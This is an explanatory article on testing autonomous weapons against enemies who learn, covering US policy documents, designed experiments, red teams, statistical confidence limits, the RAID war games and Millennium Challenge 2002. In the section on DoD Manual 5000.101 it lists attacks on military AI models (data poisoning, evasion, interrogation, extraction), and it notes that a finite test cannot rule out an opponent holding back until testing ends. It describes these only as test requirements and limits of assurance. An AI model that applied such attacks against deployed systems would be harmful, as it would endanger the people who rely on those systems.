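# Testing autonomous weapons against adaptive and intelligent adversaries

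## What is tested, against whom, and what the rules require

An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human action. Armed forces test such weapons before fielding them, mostly with methods developed for machines that face weather, distance, wear and chance. In war, the weapons also face people who want them to fail and can study how they work. Such an opponent is an adaptive adversary, meaning that his actions depend on what he has learned about the system. To test against adaptive adversaries, armed forces have soldiers and engineers, or software, play the enemy in trials.

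Suppose an army wants a small drone that circles over a road, picks out military trucks with its camera and dives on them. Testers fly it 24 times, by day and at dusk, from two heights, against parked and moving trucks, and it hits on 20 of the flights. The army buys it, and for three weeks the results in the field match the trials. During that time, the enemy's drivers examine the wreckage and compare notes on which trucks survived. They change where they park, how they cover their vehicles and when they travel, and the drone begins to miss more often than it hits. The drone hasn't changed, and the trial result was accurate, but it applied only to trucks whose drivers had never encountered the drone.

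Armies are rushing to buy autonomous weapons. Drones, including piloted ones, account for an estimated 70% of Russian casualties in Ukraine, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities*. On September 30, 2026, US Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to build and supply autonomous systems across the US military. "The pace of war is changing faster than the process to support it," he said, and testing is part of that process.

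### The weapon, the test and the opponent

The Pentagon's definition is nearly the same as the one given above. Its 2023 policy, as quoted by DefenseScoop (2023), covers systems that "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator." People agree less about which systems fit that description. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, sees the lack of an agreed meaning as a gap. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues for treating the software that fuses sensor feeds, selects targets and decides when to strike as a weapon system in its own right, regardless of the drone or missile used.

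Whether the weapon is defined as the drone or as the whole chain of software determines what a tester takes to the range. An enemy would attack the drone mostly through its camera and radio, but may also attack the wider chain through a sensor many kilometres away, which a trial of the drone alone would miss.

A developmental test takes place while engineers are still building the system, to find faults and check whether it meets its specifications. For example, the test might check whether the camera can tell a truck from a tractor at the stated distance. In an operational test, typical users operate the system under realistic conditions to judge whether it works in its missions. A drone can pass every developmental test and still fail an operational test because tired soldiers cannot launch it in the dark, or because the other side does not behave as the specification assumed.

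Testers in both settings use designed experiments, which vary chosen conditions in a set pattern so that testers can separate the effects of those conditions and state how uncertain each effect is. Each condition varied is a factor, and each value it takes is a level. The drone trial had three factors (light, height and the truck's movement) with two levels each, which makes 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 combinations. The response is the outcome that the testers record, here a hit or a miss. Replication means repeating each combination, here three times, to see how much the response varies by chance. Randomization means flying the 24 sorties in random order, so that a rising wind or a crew's improvement with practice does not coincide with changes in one of the factors.

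Half of the flights took place by day and half at dusk, and each half contained every combination of height and movement equally often. Suppose the drone hit on 11 of the 12 daytime flights and on 9 of the 12 at dusk. The estimated effect of light is then 92% − 75% = 17 percentage points, and neither height nor movement can have caused it. The standard error of that difference, the usual measure of its uncertainty, is √(0.92 × 0.08/12 + 0.75 × 0.25/12), or about 15 points. Light may therefore matter a good deal or not at all, and the testers can report this and ask for more flights. The analysis is valid only if "parked truck" means the same thing from the first flight to the last.

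Testers represent the enemy with a red team, a group of people who try to defeat the system under test. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, started its SABER programme to build a red team for battlefield AI. A red team whose drivers follow a script ("leave the tree line at 14:10, keep to 40 km/h") is not an adaptive adversary, because its behaviour is another fixed test condition. The drivers can do something the test planners had not thought of only in free play, where the opposing side chooses its own actions.

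Free play still needs limits. The threat model sets them by specifying what the opponent wants, knows and can do, and how much time and money he has. For the drone, it might describe a supply battalion that wants to deliver fuel each night, has seen the drone's wreckage but not its software, has nets and smoke but no jammers, and has a week to prepare. If the enemy instead had a captured working drone and the support of a state laboratory, the test would need a different red team and would probably produce a different hit rate. Readers therefore can learn little from a hit rate "against a red team" unless they know which threat model the team used.

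### Three time scales of adaptation

Opponents adapt at different speeds, and a test that represents one speed may leave out the others.

Within a single engagement, adaptation takes seconds or minutes. For example, a driver might hear the drone, brake and turn in under the trees. The drone has to respond with what its designers put on board, since nobody has time to change it. Testers can reproduce this fairly cheaply by letting the drivers react as they choose during each flight.

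Between engagements, the enemy has hours or days to adapt. Survivors talk to other crews, officers look for a pattern in the losses, and the next convoy leaves at a different time with wider gaps between the trucks. The equipment is the same, but the enemy has learned to use it differently. A test includes this kind of learning only if the same red team faces the drone repeatedly and finds out how each engagement ended. Using a new crew for every flight keeps the flights comparable but prevents this learning.

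Over weeks or months, enemy engineers take captured drones apart, build decoys or jammers to counter them, send this equipment to the front and train people to use it. Meanwhile, the drone's own side updates its software and sensors, so the two sides keep adapting to each other. A two-week trial is too short to capture this process. Testers can guess which countermeasures are coming and include them in the threat model, or they can keep testing after the weapon enters service.

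### What the US rules ask

The main American policy is Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). Kathleen Hicks, then deputy secretary of defense, approved it, and it took effect on January 25, 2023, replacing a 2012 version. It is best known for requiring that these weapons be designed to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force," in the wording that AP's *Trump calls for military to accelerate use of AI while protecting Americans* (2026) took from the Congressional Research Service. *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")*, an entry in the AI policy tracker AGORA, also lists requirements for testing and evaluation, and for humans to be able to intervene if a weapon starts to operate in unintended ways.

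The directive also mentions adaptive adversaries, so an enemy who learns is part of official US policy as well as a concern of test engineers. The phrase alone gives testers little guidance because it sets no time scale. A red team that improvises for an afternoon and one that works on the drone for three months could both qualify.

The directive may soon change. On June 5, 2026, President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11*, which gave the defense secretary 90 days to update the directive and ordered a review every year after that. The deadline passed on September 3, and no report of a new version had surfaced by early December. The Pentagon may have missed the deadline or issued an update without publicity. Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* describes the order as a rewrite. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is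 Up For Debate* reported that a defense bill in Congress would write some of the directive's testing protocols into law. The bill would also require the department to report incidents with autonomous weapons and to share details of its AI safety testing with lawmakers.

The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), in force since December 9, 2024, sets out procedures for operational testers. It covers operational and live-fire tests of AI-enabled and autonomous systems. Live-fire tests examine whether a system survives attack and does the intended damage. The manual concentrates on supervised learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples, as the invented drone's truck-spotter might have done. It excludes reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), generative AI and "other advanced types of AI" until testing procedures for them mature. The manual would therefore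 have no procedures for testing attack manoeuvres that a drone had learned by reinforcement learning, even though these may well be where an enemy would most like to provoke a mistake.

The manual's strictest safeguard is its requirement for two test datasets. Developers and testers share one, so that both measure the model in the same way. Testers also keep an independent dataset, which developers never see and which has no items in common with the others. It has to represent real operations, allow for spurious or erroneous inputs, and include examples unlike those in training. This protects the army against a developer who has tuned the model to the test, knowingly or not. It offers less protection against an enemy, because the dataset draws on existing scenarios, such as the department's planning scenarios, and a truck in a stored image can't react to the drone. Testers are supposed to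 enlarge the dataset over time, but they can add an enemy's new habits only after someone has observed or imagined them.

Deliberate attack comes in most firmly under live-fire testing. There, testers must include counter-AI techniques and four named kinds of attack:

- data poisoning, which corrupts the data that a model learns from or that testers use to check it;
- evasion, which deceives the system into a wrong result;
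- interrogation, which draws information out of it by queries;
- extraction, which retrieves specific information or features from data.

The wording is looser for operational tests. Robustness against adversarial inputs is one example of what to measure, and the model's evaluation "may include" tracking its performance under adversarial attack. However, test plans must account for conditions that could push the system outside its expected limits, such as malicious data poisoning.

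The evasion requirement lists types of attack but does not require an opponent who adapts. Testers could meet its wording with either a fixed set of altered images or a red team that watches the drone fail and uses what it saw to design the next deception. The general methods that the manual gives as examples have the same limit. Fuzz testing feeds a system random and unexpected inputs, and combinatorial testing works through the interactions among input parameters. Both can find faults that a person would overlook, but neither involves an adversary who wants the drone to miss and chooses each move accordingly.

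The test procedures in the Department of Defense's manual do not mention a red team or an opponent who learns. This is limited evidence of a gap, because the manual refers testers to companion documents for much of the general procedure, and an operational test may include an opposing force under those documents. A line on simulation is stronger evidence. It tells testers who are checking whether a simulated environment is good enough to use to focus on how faithfully it represents the system's own performance and the environment. It does not mention the simulated enemy's behaviour, although the result of a simulated battle depends on that just as much.

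Two other provisions help a tester who does want a serious opponent. The manual directs test organizations to seek contracts that give them access to the developer's training data, methods and trained models. The stated purpose is to check the developer's results, but the same access would let a red team play an enemy who has captured the weapon and understands how it works. The manual also covers the slowest of the time scales, at least on paper, by requiring programmes to plan to re-evaluate their measures of effectiveness while the system is in service, partly because of the "rapidly changing threat environment".

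Developmental testers have more direct guidance in the Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook*, published in September 2025. It offers advice, mainly to independent government test teams, and imposes no duties. Adversarial testing has its own section among the methods for an overall test strategy, taking up about two of roughly 190 pages. The guidebook lists exploitable vulnerabilities among the main challenges, along with "black box" components whose performance in untested scenarios is unknown. Those components matter for adversarial testing because an opponent has every reason to look for such scenarios.

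The section on adversarial testing includes the caveat that testers' assumptions about the adversary may not match the real threats. A red team that expects jamming may spend its weeks on the drone's radio link while the real enemy buys nets. The drone would then have good test results against an opponent it never faces. Writing down the threat model does not prevent this mismatch, but it lets intelligence officers later compare the assumed enemy with the real one and identify which results no longer apply.

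It is hard to tell from outside how far programmes follow such guidance. One of the few sources is a survey of officials on ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects, published on October 14, 2026, by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the audit agency of the US Congress. Six of the ten said their teams had identified risks in using the system in an operational environment, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). Four said their project's requirements did not align with the department's tenets for responsible AI. Those tenets come from a 2021 memo, which Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, distinguished from a department instruction. Some of the projects were at an early stage, and not all of them were weapons, so the survey reveals little about how well anyone tests against an enemy. But three of the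 ten officials did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their system once it was in use. The tenets encourage monitoring after deployment, which is when an enemy's new countermeasures would first show up in the results.

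## Why an opponent is not a fixed test condition

Test plans usually treat the enemy like the weather, as one more condition that testers set before each run. In the drone trial, "parked truck" and "moving truck" were two such settings. As an equation, the usual model is

Y = f(s, e, a) + ε

where Y is the response, s the system under test, e the environment and a the opponent's setting. The function f gives the average response under those conditions, and ε is the chance variation between runs. Because the testers assign a, they can separate its effect from those of the other conditions.

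The National Research Council's *Statistics, Testing, and Defense Acquisition* (1998), a review of how the Pentagon plans operational tests, gives an invented example. Testers fire two missiles from each of four distances (one, two, three and four miles), one in clear air and one through an obscurant such as smoke, and measure how far each misses. The obscurant raises the miss distance from 6 to 15 at one mile and from 32 to 40 at four miles, and by an average of 10.5 over the four distances. In the model, the obscurant has the same effect at every distance. If that is right, every shot helps to estimate the effects of both distance and the obscurant. The estimate for each combination then has 0.625 times the variance of a single shot, so testers can learn the same amount from fewer missiles.

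The Pentagon's operational test office, DOT&E, teaches the same approach. Its training slides, collected in *Appendices to the Test Science Roadmap* (2013), describe a test of the Apache Block III attack helicopter in which planners varied the aircraft type, light, mission and drone support but held the type and skill of the opposing force constant. This made the comparison between aircraft fair, because a more skilled opposing force on the days the new helicopter flew would have made it look worse than it was.

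### An enemy who chooses

In war, the enemy decides when to make smoke, and he can decide after seeing what the missile does. The fixed setting a therefore becomes a choice that depends on the system and on his information I:

Y = f(s, e, a(s, I)) + ε

The enemy might learn about the drone from wreckage, survivors' reports or a captured working model. He may change his response when the army changes the drone, or when he learns more about the same drone.

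Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, give an example in which the better defence changes with what the attacker knows, even though his aims and options stay the same. An attacker can strike one of two ports. Plan A has a 30% chance of success and plan B 60%, and both sides know these odds. A defender who expects the attacker to choose the better odds spends his whole budget guarding against B. But if the attacker can find out beforehand whether B would work, in 40% of cases he learns that it would not and turns to A. With the example's casualty figures, guarding only against B then saves an expected 540,000 lives, while splitting the same budget between the ports saves 576,000.

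### Three tactics and three averages

Suppose the drone's testers distinguish three enemy tactics: convoys drive in the open, cover their trucks with nets, or travel among decoys. After many flights, they know the drone's success rate against each tactic quite precisely. The overall success rate is the average of these three rates, weighted by how often the enemy uses each tactic.

| | Open road | Nets | Decoys | Overall success |
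|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 95% | 80% | 30% | |
| Equal weights | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 68% |
| Weights from past enemy behaviour | 0.70 | 0.25 | 0.05 | 88% |
| Enemy who has found the third tactic | 0 | 0 | 1 | 30% |

The 68% is the plain average from a balanced experiment. The 88% looks more realistic, and testers often read requirements in a similar way. The National Research Council explains that a missile's required hit rate of 0.80, for example, could be an average over scenarios weighted by frequency and military importance. But the past frequencies come from a time when drivers had no reason to hide from this drone, so decoys made up only 5% of the record. Once the enemy needs decoys, an army that expected to miss about one truck in eight may miss seven in ten.

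The 30% isn't a forecast either. Decoys cost money and may slow a convoy down, and a commander who urgently needs fuel may accept more losses to get it sooner. If half of his convoys used decoys and the rest kept to the old mix of open road and nets, the drone would succeed about 61% of the time. He might also find a fourth tactic that works better than decoys, and the table gives no lower limit on the drone's success rate against it. *Test and Evaluation Framework for Multi-Agent Systems of Autonomous Intelligent Agents* (Lanus, Hernandez and colleagues, 2021) warns that it may be impossible to define advanced adversaries' capabilities in advance.

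Testers also choose flights partly by how often conditions occurred in the past. In its slides, DOT&E advises planners to consider how likely each level of a test condition is in operations, vary the common levels systematically, and only demonstrate the infrequent ones. This is reasonable for rain or temperature, but if planners applied it to enemy tactics, they would fly only a few tests with the decoys, which the army most needs to know about.

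An enemy who learns the defender's estimates can also make them wrong. Brown and Cox imagine an attacker who knows how experts have ranked five possible attacks by likelihood. He avoids the top two because the defender may have prepared for them, and the bottom two because they seem unlikely to work. The attacks the experts rank as most likely therefore have zero probability, whatever ranking they produce.

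### Dependent runs and changing effects

The usual formulas for uncertainty, including the standard error in the drone trial, assume that runs are independent, so that the result of one flight does not influence the next. A red team that learns breaks this assumption, even if it follows a simple rule without studying the drone or planning ahead. Suppose the red team repeats a tactic each time the convoy gets through and switches to the next tactic on the list when the convoy loses a truck. It then stays with the open road for an average of 1/0.95 = 1.05 runs, with nets for 1/0.80 = 1.25 runs and with decoys for 1/0.30 = 3.33 runs. In the long run it uses decoys 59% of the time, and the drone succeeds on 53% of runs.

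This red team's mix of tactics also depends on the weapon. If engineers raised the drone's success rate against decoys to 60%, the same rule would reduce the share of runs with decoys to 42%. The tester therefore can't apply one fixed distribution of enemy behaviour to every version of the drone.

Human opponents can make test results depend on one another in less obvious ways. According to the National Research Council, planners of the Longbow Apache helicopter's test calculated that they needed about 325 firing opportunities for each of two aircraft to detect a ten-point improvement in hit probability over the older Apache, with a 10% risk of error in either direction. The calculation treats each opportunity as separate evidence, but a single mock battle produced many of them, and one good idea from the opposing commander could have affected every shot in that battle.

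Randomizing the order of runs keeps the opponent's learning from favouring one weapon over another, but averaging the results hides how much that learning reduced each weapon's success.

An effect can also have a different size in war than in the test. Suppose a software update raises the drone's success against decoys from 30% to 90% and changes nothing else. A test that holds the tactic fixed correctly reports a gain of 60 points. In war, an enemy who had relied on decoys would go back to nets, against which the drone succeeds 80% of the time. The gain in war is then

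50 points = 60 (tested effect) − 10 (effect of the enemy's switch)

Relying on weighted averages can therefore lead developers to fund the wrong improvements. An update that raises success on the open road from 95% to 99% adds 2.8 points to the average weighted by the enemy's past behaviour, while one that raises success against decoys from 30% to 60% adds only 1.5. But once the enemy has learned to use decoys every time, the open-road update gains nothing and the decoy update gains 30 points. Game-theoretic test plans, covered in a later section, try to account for such reactions.

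### Sixty trials without a defeat

Confidence limits have the same weakness. Suppose a red team fails to defeat the drone in any of 60 trials. If the trials are independent and each has the same probability p of a defeat, the probability of this result is (1 − p)^60. The highest p that gives this result at least a 5% chance is 1 − 0.05^(1/60), or 4.9%. Testers would say with 95% confidence that the defeat rate is below about 5%.

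Engineers use this reasoning for safety systems that must act on demand. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) describes the usual assumptions that demands occur at random according to an operational profile, which describes how often each kind of demand arises in use, and that successes are independent and identically distributed. With enough trials, the method can support very strict limits. The target for the protection system of Britain's Sizewell B nuclear plant was a failure probability of one in 10,000 demands. To have 99% confidence in that limit, testers need between 10,000 and 100,000 demands, according to *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022). The same paper offers a theorem for checking how well such confidence holds up when assessors doubt the independence assumption.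 An opponent, unlike a reactor fault, can study the system before acting.

The drone's 5% limit applies in war only if the enemy chooses tactics as the red team did. Suppose that open roads and nets never defeat the drone but a third tactic defeats it 70% of the time. If the red team tries that tactic in a share w of the trials, the defeat rate is 0.7w. Sixty trials without a defeat show only that 0.7w is probably below 4.9%, so the red team could have tried the tactic in as many as 7% of trials without contradicting the result. If the red team never thought of the tactic, running more trials would reveal nothing about it.

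Dependence between trials weakens the limit further. If five crews fly 12 trials each and every crew settles on one approach at the start, the test has only five independent attempts to find a winning tactic. With no defeats in five attempts, the 95% upper limit on the share of crews that would find a winning tactic is 1 − 0.05^(1/5), or 45%. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (Singh, 2026) shows that a finite test also cannot rule out an opponent who holds back until the test is over.

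### The sampling problem without an enemy

Testers of autonomous systems may be unable to draw a representative sample even when nobody is trying to defeat the system. Sparrow, Tate and colleagues made this argument in *Assessing the Quality of Decision-making by Autonomous Systems* (2018), written for the Institute for Defense Analyses, a non-profit that runs research centres for the US government. An autonomous machine's decision depends on its current inputs, its memory, its mission and the actions open to it, and there are far too many combinations of these to test. To draw a representative sample, testers need to know roughly how often each combination will arise in use. Sparrow and colleagues argue that, for autonomous systems, these frequencies are likely to be unknown "even in the absence of an adversary". More trials would make the estimate of the system's performance more precise,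 but the estimate still might not apply to actual use.

Sparrow and colleagues argue that designed experiments do not remove the difficulty. These experiments test selected points and use a model to estimate performance between them, which works well if performance changes smoothly. A complex autonomous system's decisions may shift abruptly after a small change in its inputs, so testers can't guarantee that their points cover the possible conditions adequately. The paper exempts simpler machines, such as anti-lock brakes, which compare a few sensor readings with thresholds.

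This argument is based on how the systems work, and the paper does not measure how wrong a sample-based estimate would be for any particular weapon. A drone that looks for trucks along one road has a narrower task than a machine that plans its own mission, but the drone's camera still receives far more varied input than a brake sensor does.

*Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) takes the opposite position on statistics, arguing that because an AI system draws statistical conclusions by design, testers can judge its quality only by statistical methods. It also requires the test data to be complete and representative of the target environment. The Institute for Defense Analyses paper expresses doubt that testers can meet this requirement. Another reason for doubt is that an enemy can change the target environment after testers have described it.

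An adversary gains more from discovering a weakness if the machines he faces are alike. Sparrow and colleagues point out that autonomous machines with the same design and training are likely to fail in the same way, perhaps at the same time. If decoys fool one drone, they will probably fool the rest, and the adversary can use them with every convoy.

### What designed experiments still measure

Tests without an active enemy can at least rule out bad weapons, since a drone that misses trucks on a quiet road is unlikely to hit them among decoys. *A perspective on civilian-to-defence research transfer to SDD* (2026) goes too far in arguing that a model validated only under nominal conditions provides no evidence of how it will behave once an adversary is present.

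In *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026) divide the case for trusting a system into claims, evidence and an argument that connects the two. After reviewing 240 documented testing practices, they concluded that AI agents, which pursue goals over many steps and may retain memories between tasks, weaken the argument more than the evidence. The argument is also the weak point in the drone example. The drone's success rates of 95%, 80% and 30% are sound evidence, but it is a mistake to infer a wartime average from them without asking who will choose the tactics.

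Any forecast needs those three rates. If intelligence officers revise their estimate of how many decoys the enemy has, analysts can recalculate the overall figure without another flight. Risk analysts quoted in Newswise's *risk analysts propose new ways to assess terrorist risk* defend probabilistic methods on similar grounds. They say these methods still have an important role in assessing an adversary's capabilities, the vulnerabilities of its targets and the consequences of an attack.

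Designed experiments can also measure a tactic's effect more reliably than combat records do. In an invented record from Brown and Cox, type A attacks succeeded 46% of the time and type B attacks only 11%. But elite attackers had carried out most of the A attacks, and ordinary attackers nearly all the B attacks. Elite attackers succeeded in 50% of their A attacks and 91% of their B attacks, while ordinary attackers succeeded in 5% of their A attacks and 10% of their B attacks. Type B was therefore more dangerous in both groups, despite its lower overall success rate. Testers can avoid this error by assigning tactics to crews at random, so that skilled crews do not all use the same one.

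A US Navy test shows the value of separating results by condition. When the Navy tested mine detection on its Virginia-class submarines a second time, average performance appeared to have fallen. DOT&E broke the results down by mine type and found that the upgraded sonar array on the submarine's chin performed about as well as before, but the mix of mines in the test field had changed. In war, the enemy chooses that mix, and a navy that knows its detection rate for each type can work out which minefield would be most dangerous to it.

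Fixed conditions also make results comparable. Two drones that face the same tactics in the same proportions can be compared fairly, even if neither score predicts performance in war. Pooling data across conditions in a statistical model narrowed the confidence intervals by 25 to 50% in one of DOT&E's examples. But if detecting a ten-point difference takes about 325 opportunities per aircraft, detecting it separately for each of three tactics takes nearly 1,000.

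Testers can keep the structure of a designed experiment and still let the enemy choose. They assign what the opponent knows and has, call it k, and leave his moves to him:

Y = g(s, e, k) + ε

One red team might receive only a description of the drone, another its wreckage and a third a working model, all with equal time to prepare. The testers record which tactics each team chooses and compare the drone's success across the three levels of k. The difference in success includes the effect of the opponent's reaction, which a test with fixed tactics leaves out. It also depends on how inventive the teams are, so the testers need several teams at each level, in layouts that the next section describes.

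## Designing experiments around human opponents who learn

Military testers have long disagreed about how much freedom to give the opposing side. Kass (2009), in *Framework For Understanding Experiment Design Validity*, a briefing for Pentagon test officials, describes two camps that both want more rigorous experiments. One wants realistic scenarios and enemies who adapt without restriction, while the other wants fewer variables, tighter control, more trials and random order. Kass thinks rigour requires all of these, although no experiment can fully provide them. For example, repeating a scenario makes an estimate more precise, but the players learn the scenario, so later runs are less like war.

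### The case for control and the case for free play

Dunn and Fowler (2012), who worked at the US Army Evaluation Center, argued for control in *Merging Operational Realism with DOE Methods in Operational Testing*. They complained that the desire for realistic free play traditionally rules out or limits quantitative methods. If an opposing commander moves only at night, the testers get no daytime data, and they cannot compare two vehicles fairly if he fights each one differently.

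One solution is to let the unit with the new equipment play freely and to restrict almost everyone else. The opposing force becomes a "challenging enabler, not competitor". It fights hard within each encounter, but the test team decides when the encounter happens and what triggers it. Dunn and Fowler applied this to a modified Stryker scout vehicle. They planned 16 missions covering three mission types, by day and night, with and without a dismounted sensor. If a factor's effect was as large as the random noise, the test had at least a 91% chance of detecting it, at a 10% risk of a false alarm. The plan also set aside time at the end to make up any combinations missed because of free play.

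This works well for finding out whether scouts can set up a sensor in the dark, but less well for the truck-hunting drone, because the convoy would have to leave at dusk whenever the test plan called for a dusk run. Its commander could not wait for fog or send the fuel by river, even if that seemed better, so the trial would measure the drone's success against convoys that turn up where the testers need them.

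Free play can also expose problems that nobody planned to look for. McCue (2003), in *The Practice of Military Experimentation*, drew on four years as an analyst at the US Marine Corps' Warfighting Laboratory. For Urban Warrior, a series of experiments in city fighting, the laboratory wanted an enemy that resembled low-grade infantry and picked combat engineers. The engineers used their skills to build formidable obstacles in and around the buildings. The series eventually revealed basic flaws in the urban tactics the Marines were teaching, which McCue considers its most important finding.

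The same engineers played the enemy in the first four experiments and learned from each one, while every unit they fought was new to the series. If a later unit did worse than an earlier one, its tactics might have been worse, or the engineers might have become better at playing the enemy.

### When learning looks like a difference between weapons

The US Army's plan for testing the Stryker armoured vehicle had a similar weakness. The Army wanted to compare a Stryker brigade with a light infantry brigade, each fighting mock battles against an opposing force. In the National Academies' *Operational Test Design and Evaluation of the Interim Armored Vehicle*, a panel of statisticians and other experts was "very concerned" that other changes would be confounded with the comparison, meaning the data could not separate their effects from the vehicle's. The Army planned to run the two sets of battles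 at different times, so foliage and temperature might differ. The players might also learn or tire between the first battle and the last.

In the test-design chapter of *Statistical Design*, a National Academies panel proposed two ways to limit the effect of players' learning on the results. The first was to use four separate groups of players: the Stryker unit, the light infantry unit and a different opposing force for each. Neither opposing force could then use what it had learned from one brigade against the other. The second was to alternate teams between the two systems from one repetition to the next, which would spread learning and fatigue over both. The panel recognized that either change might be very difficult so late in the planning.

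Because the four-group proposal has only one opposing force per brigade, testers could not distinguish the effect of a cleverer commander on one side from a difference between the vehicles. The panel expected differences between groups to be a smaller problem than learning, but offered no measurements to support this. Testers could check this expectation by using several opposing forces per brigade.

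When a test alternates between systems, the result depends on their order. Kass gives an example in which a unit uses a current system on two days and a future system on two days. The systems are equally good, and each earns one point a day. Practice adds nothing on the first day, one point on the second, two on the third and three on the fourth, so the daily scores are 1, 2, 3 and 4.

| Order over four days | Current system | Future system |
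|---|---|---|
| Current, current, future, future | 3 | 7 |
| Current, future, current, future | 4 | 6 |
| Current, future, future, current | 5 | 5 |

The last order, called counterbalanced, removes the false difference because practice adds the same amount each day. But people often learn quickly at first and then level off. If practice instead added 0, 2, 3 and 3 points, the same order would give the current system 5 points and the future system 7.

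If testers can't counterbalance, McCue advises running the new equipment first and the old equipment second. Any learning by the users then helps the old equipment, so if the new equipment still wins, its advantage is probably real. This reasoning holds when the users do most of the learning. When the enemy learns, the old equipment looks worse than it is because it faces a more experienced opponent. A tester who worries mainly about a learning red team should therefore run the new weapon second. If both sides learn, either order could favor the new weapon.

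Kass also suggests training the opposing force to its maximum performance before the trials begin. Both weapons then face an equally skilled enemy, and a weapon that does well has passed a hard test. But the testers no longer see how long the enemy took to reach that level, or which discoveries helped it improve. An army deciding how many drones to buy would want to know whether it has three weeks or a year before the enemy learns to counter them.

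### Blind war games with a free-playing enemy

DARPA's RAID programme, which ran from 2004 to 2008, combined a free-playing opponent with a controlled comparison. Its software estimated where hidden enemy fighters were and what they would do next, work that a commander's staff normally does. In *Approaches to Validation of Information Fusion Systems*, Kott and Milks (2016) describe experiments held about every six months from 2004 to 2006, each with 20 to 30 war games over about two weeks.

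People made the decisions, and a computer simulated the battle. In a typical game, the friendly side had 18 four-man teams and five armoured vehicles, and the enemy had 20 three-man teams in a city district two kilometres square. Four human assistants advised the friendly commander in half of the games, and RAID replaced them in the other half. The organisers randomised which games used RAID, which commander played each game, and when.

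Five or six retired officers played the enemy without a set plan. They sat apart from the friendly side, and nobody told them whether they faced the human staff or the software. In interviews afterwards, they confirmed that they had been unable to tell. According to *Predicting Enemy's Actions Improves Commander Decision-Making* (2016), another account of the programme, the organisers limited the freedom of some enemy teams by assigning them emotions. The players had to act these out and log what they did.

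Analysts scored each estimate by drawing a circle around every fighter position estimated by the staff or RAID, then enlarging the circles until they contained half of the fighters' actual positions. A smaller radius therefore meant a better estimate. The radius was 76 metres or less in 60% of RAID's estimates and 115 metres or less in 60% of the human staff's. It was 50 metres or less in about 34% of RAID's estimates and about 10% of the staff's.

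These results measure how accurate the estimates were, not which side won more battles. The measure also ignores the half of the fighters that an estimate located least accurately, and Kott and Milks concede that requiring the circles to cover 60% instead of 50% could change the conclusions considerably. They give no margins of error for the two percentages.

An error of 100 metres may mean that the software is poor or that the enemy hid well, and weapon tests face the same ambiguity. The experiment addressed this by comparing the software with a human staff. If the staff does just as badly against the same enemy, hiding is the likelier explanation. Kott and Milks argue that the gap between software and staff should therefore stay fairly constant across enemies of different skill. This assumes that no deception affects one much more than the other.

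An enemy could break that assumption with a trick that fools software but not people. The officers in the RAID games had little reason to look for one, because they didn't know when they were facing software. Keeping them blind made the comparison fair but prevented a kind of learning that matters for autonomous weapons, since a convoy commander will usually know that a machine is hunting his trucks. Testers could run the blind games first, then tell a second group of red teams what they face and give them time to study it. Comparing the weapon's performance against the two groups would give an estimate of how much that knowledge helps the enemy.

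### Withdrawing the opponent's freedom: Millennium Challenge 2002

The best-known dispute over free play concerns Millennium Challenge 2002, an American war game that mixed live forces with simulation. The organisers restricted the opponent partway through. The game ran from July 24 to August 15, according to the Pentagon's transcript *Gen. Kernan And Maj. Gen. Cash Discuss Millennium Challenge's Lessons Learned* (2002). US Joint Forces Command sponsored it at the request of Congress. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that it cost $250 million and involved some 13,500 people.

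Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine lieutenant general, commanded the enemy side, a fictitious state in the Persian Gulf. Early in the game, he decided to strike first at a fleet of 16 American ships, as OODA Loop recounts. According to the reference article *Millennium Challenge 2002*, his cruise missiles sank all 16. The organisers then suspended the exercise, restored the American force and started again with heavy restrictions on the enemy, and the American side won.

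The organisers had reasons for this. General William Kernan, who led the command, said that in a real operation the whole fleet would probably not have been so close to shore. The blog post *How MC 02 played out from USJFCOM's perspective* (2006) sets out the argument that the navy typically fights from over the horizon, out of range of most fire and with room to use its defences fully. On this account, Van Riper had exploited a feature of the exercise that would not have existed in a real operation. Vice Admiral Marty Mayer, Kernan's deputy, said that the enemy side had been free in some parts and constrained in others to make the experiment and certain pieces of the exercise possible. An exercise with thousands of live participants can't easily stop when one side loses its fleet near the start.

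Kernan's point justifies moving the ships and repeating the attack, but not restricting the enemy afterwards, because a fleet in a realistic position could still have faced an opponent who was free to choose. The need to keep the exercise going is a better reason for restrictions, but results under them can't show how the American plan would fare against a free opponent. Task & Purpose's *The lost lesson of Millennium Challenge 2002* reports that the command's own review acknowledged the constraints on free play.

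Van Riper's main complaint was about how the command would use the results. In an interview reprinted in *The Millennium Challenge Of 2002* (2025), he said he was angry about the money but angrier that an idea "never truly validated" was going to operational forces. The idea was Rapid Decisive Operations, the command's concept for fighting a war in 2007. A declassified memo from August 2002, *Opposition Force Senior Mentor's Observations of Millennium Challenge* (2002), criticizes the experiment's objectives for covering how to run the event instead of how to appraise the concept. According to the memo, the analysis plan defined success as validating, refining, modifying or revising the concept, and did not include rejecting it. In McCue's terms, an event with only one possible outcome is a demonstration, and an experiment must be able to turn out in more than one way, with each outcome answering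 the question differently.

McCue accepts that organisers sometimes have to restart a game after an early defeat, but warns of two dangers. The opposing force may conclude that the game will go on until it loses, and stop trying. Everyone may also later remember the victory and treat the defeat as an aberration. He recommends telling all the players, and stating in the report, that the defeat counts at least as much as the result after the restart.

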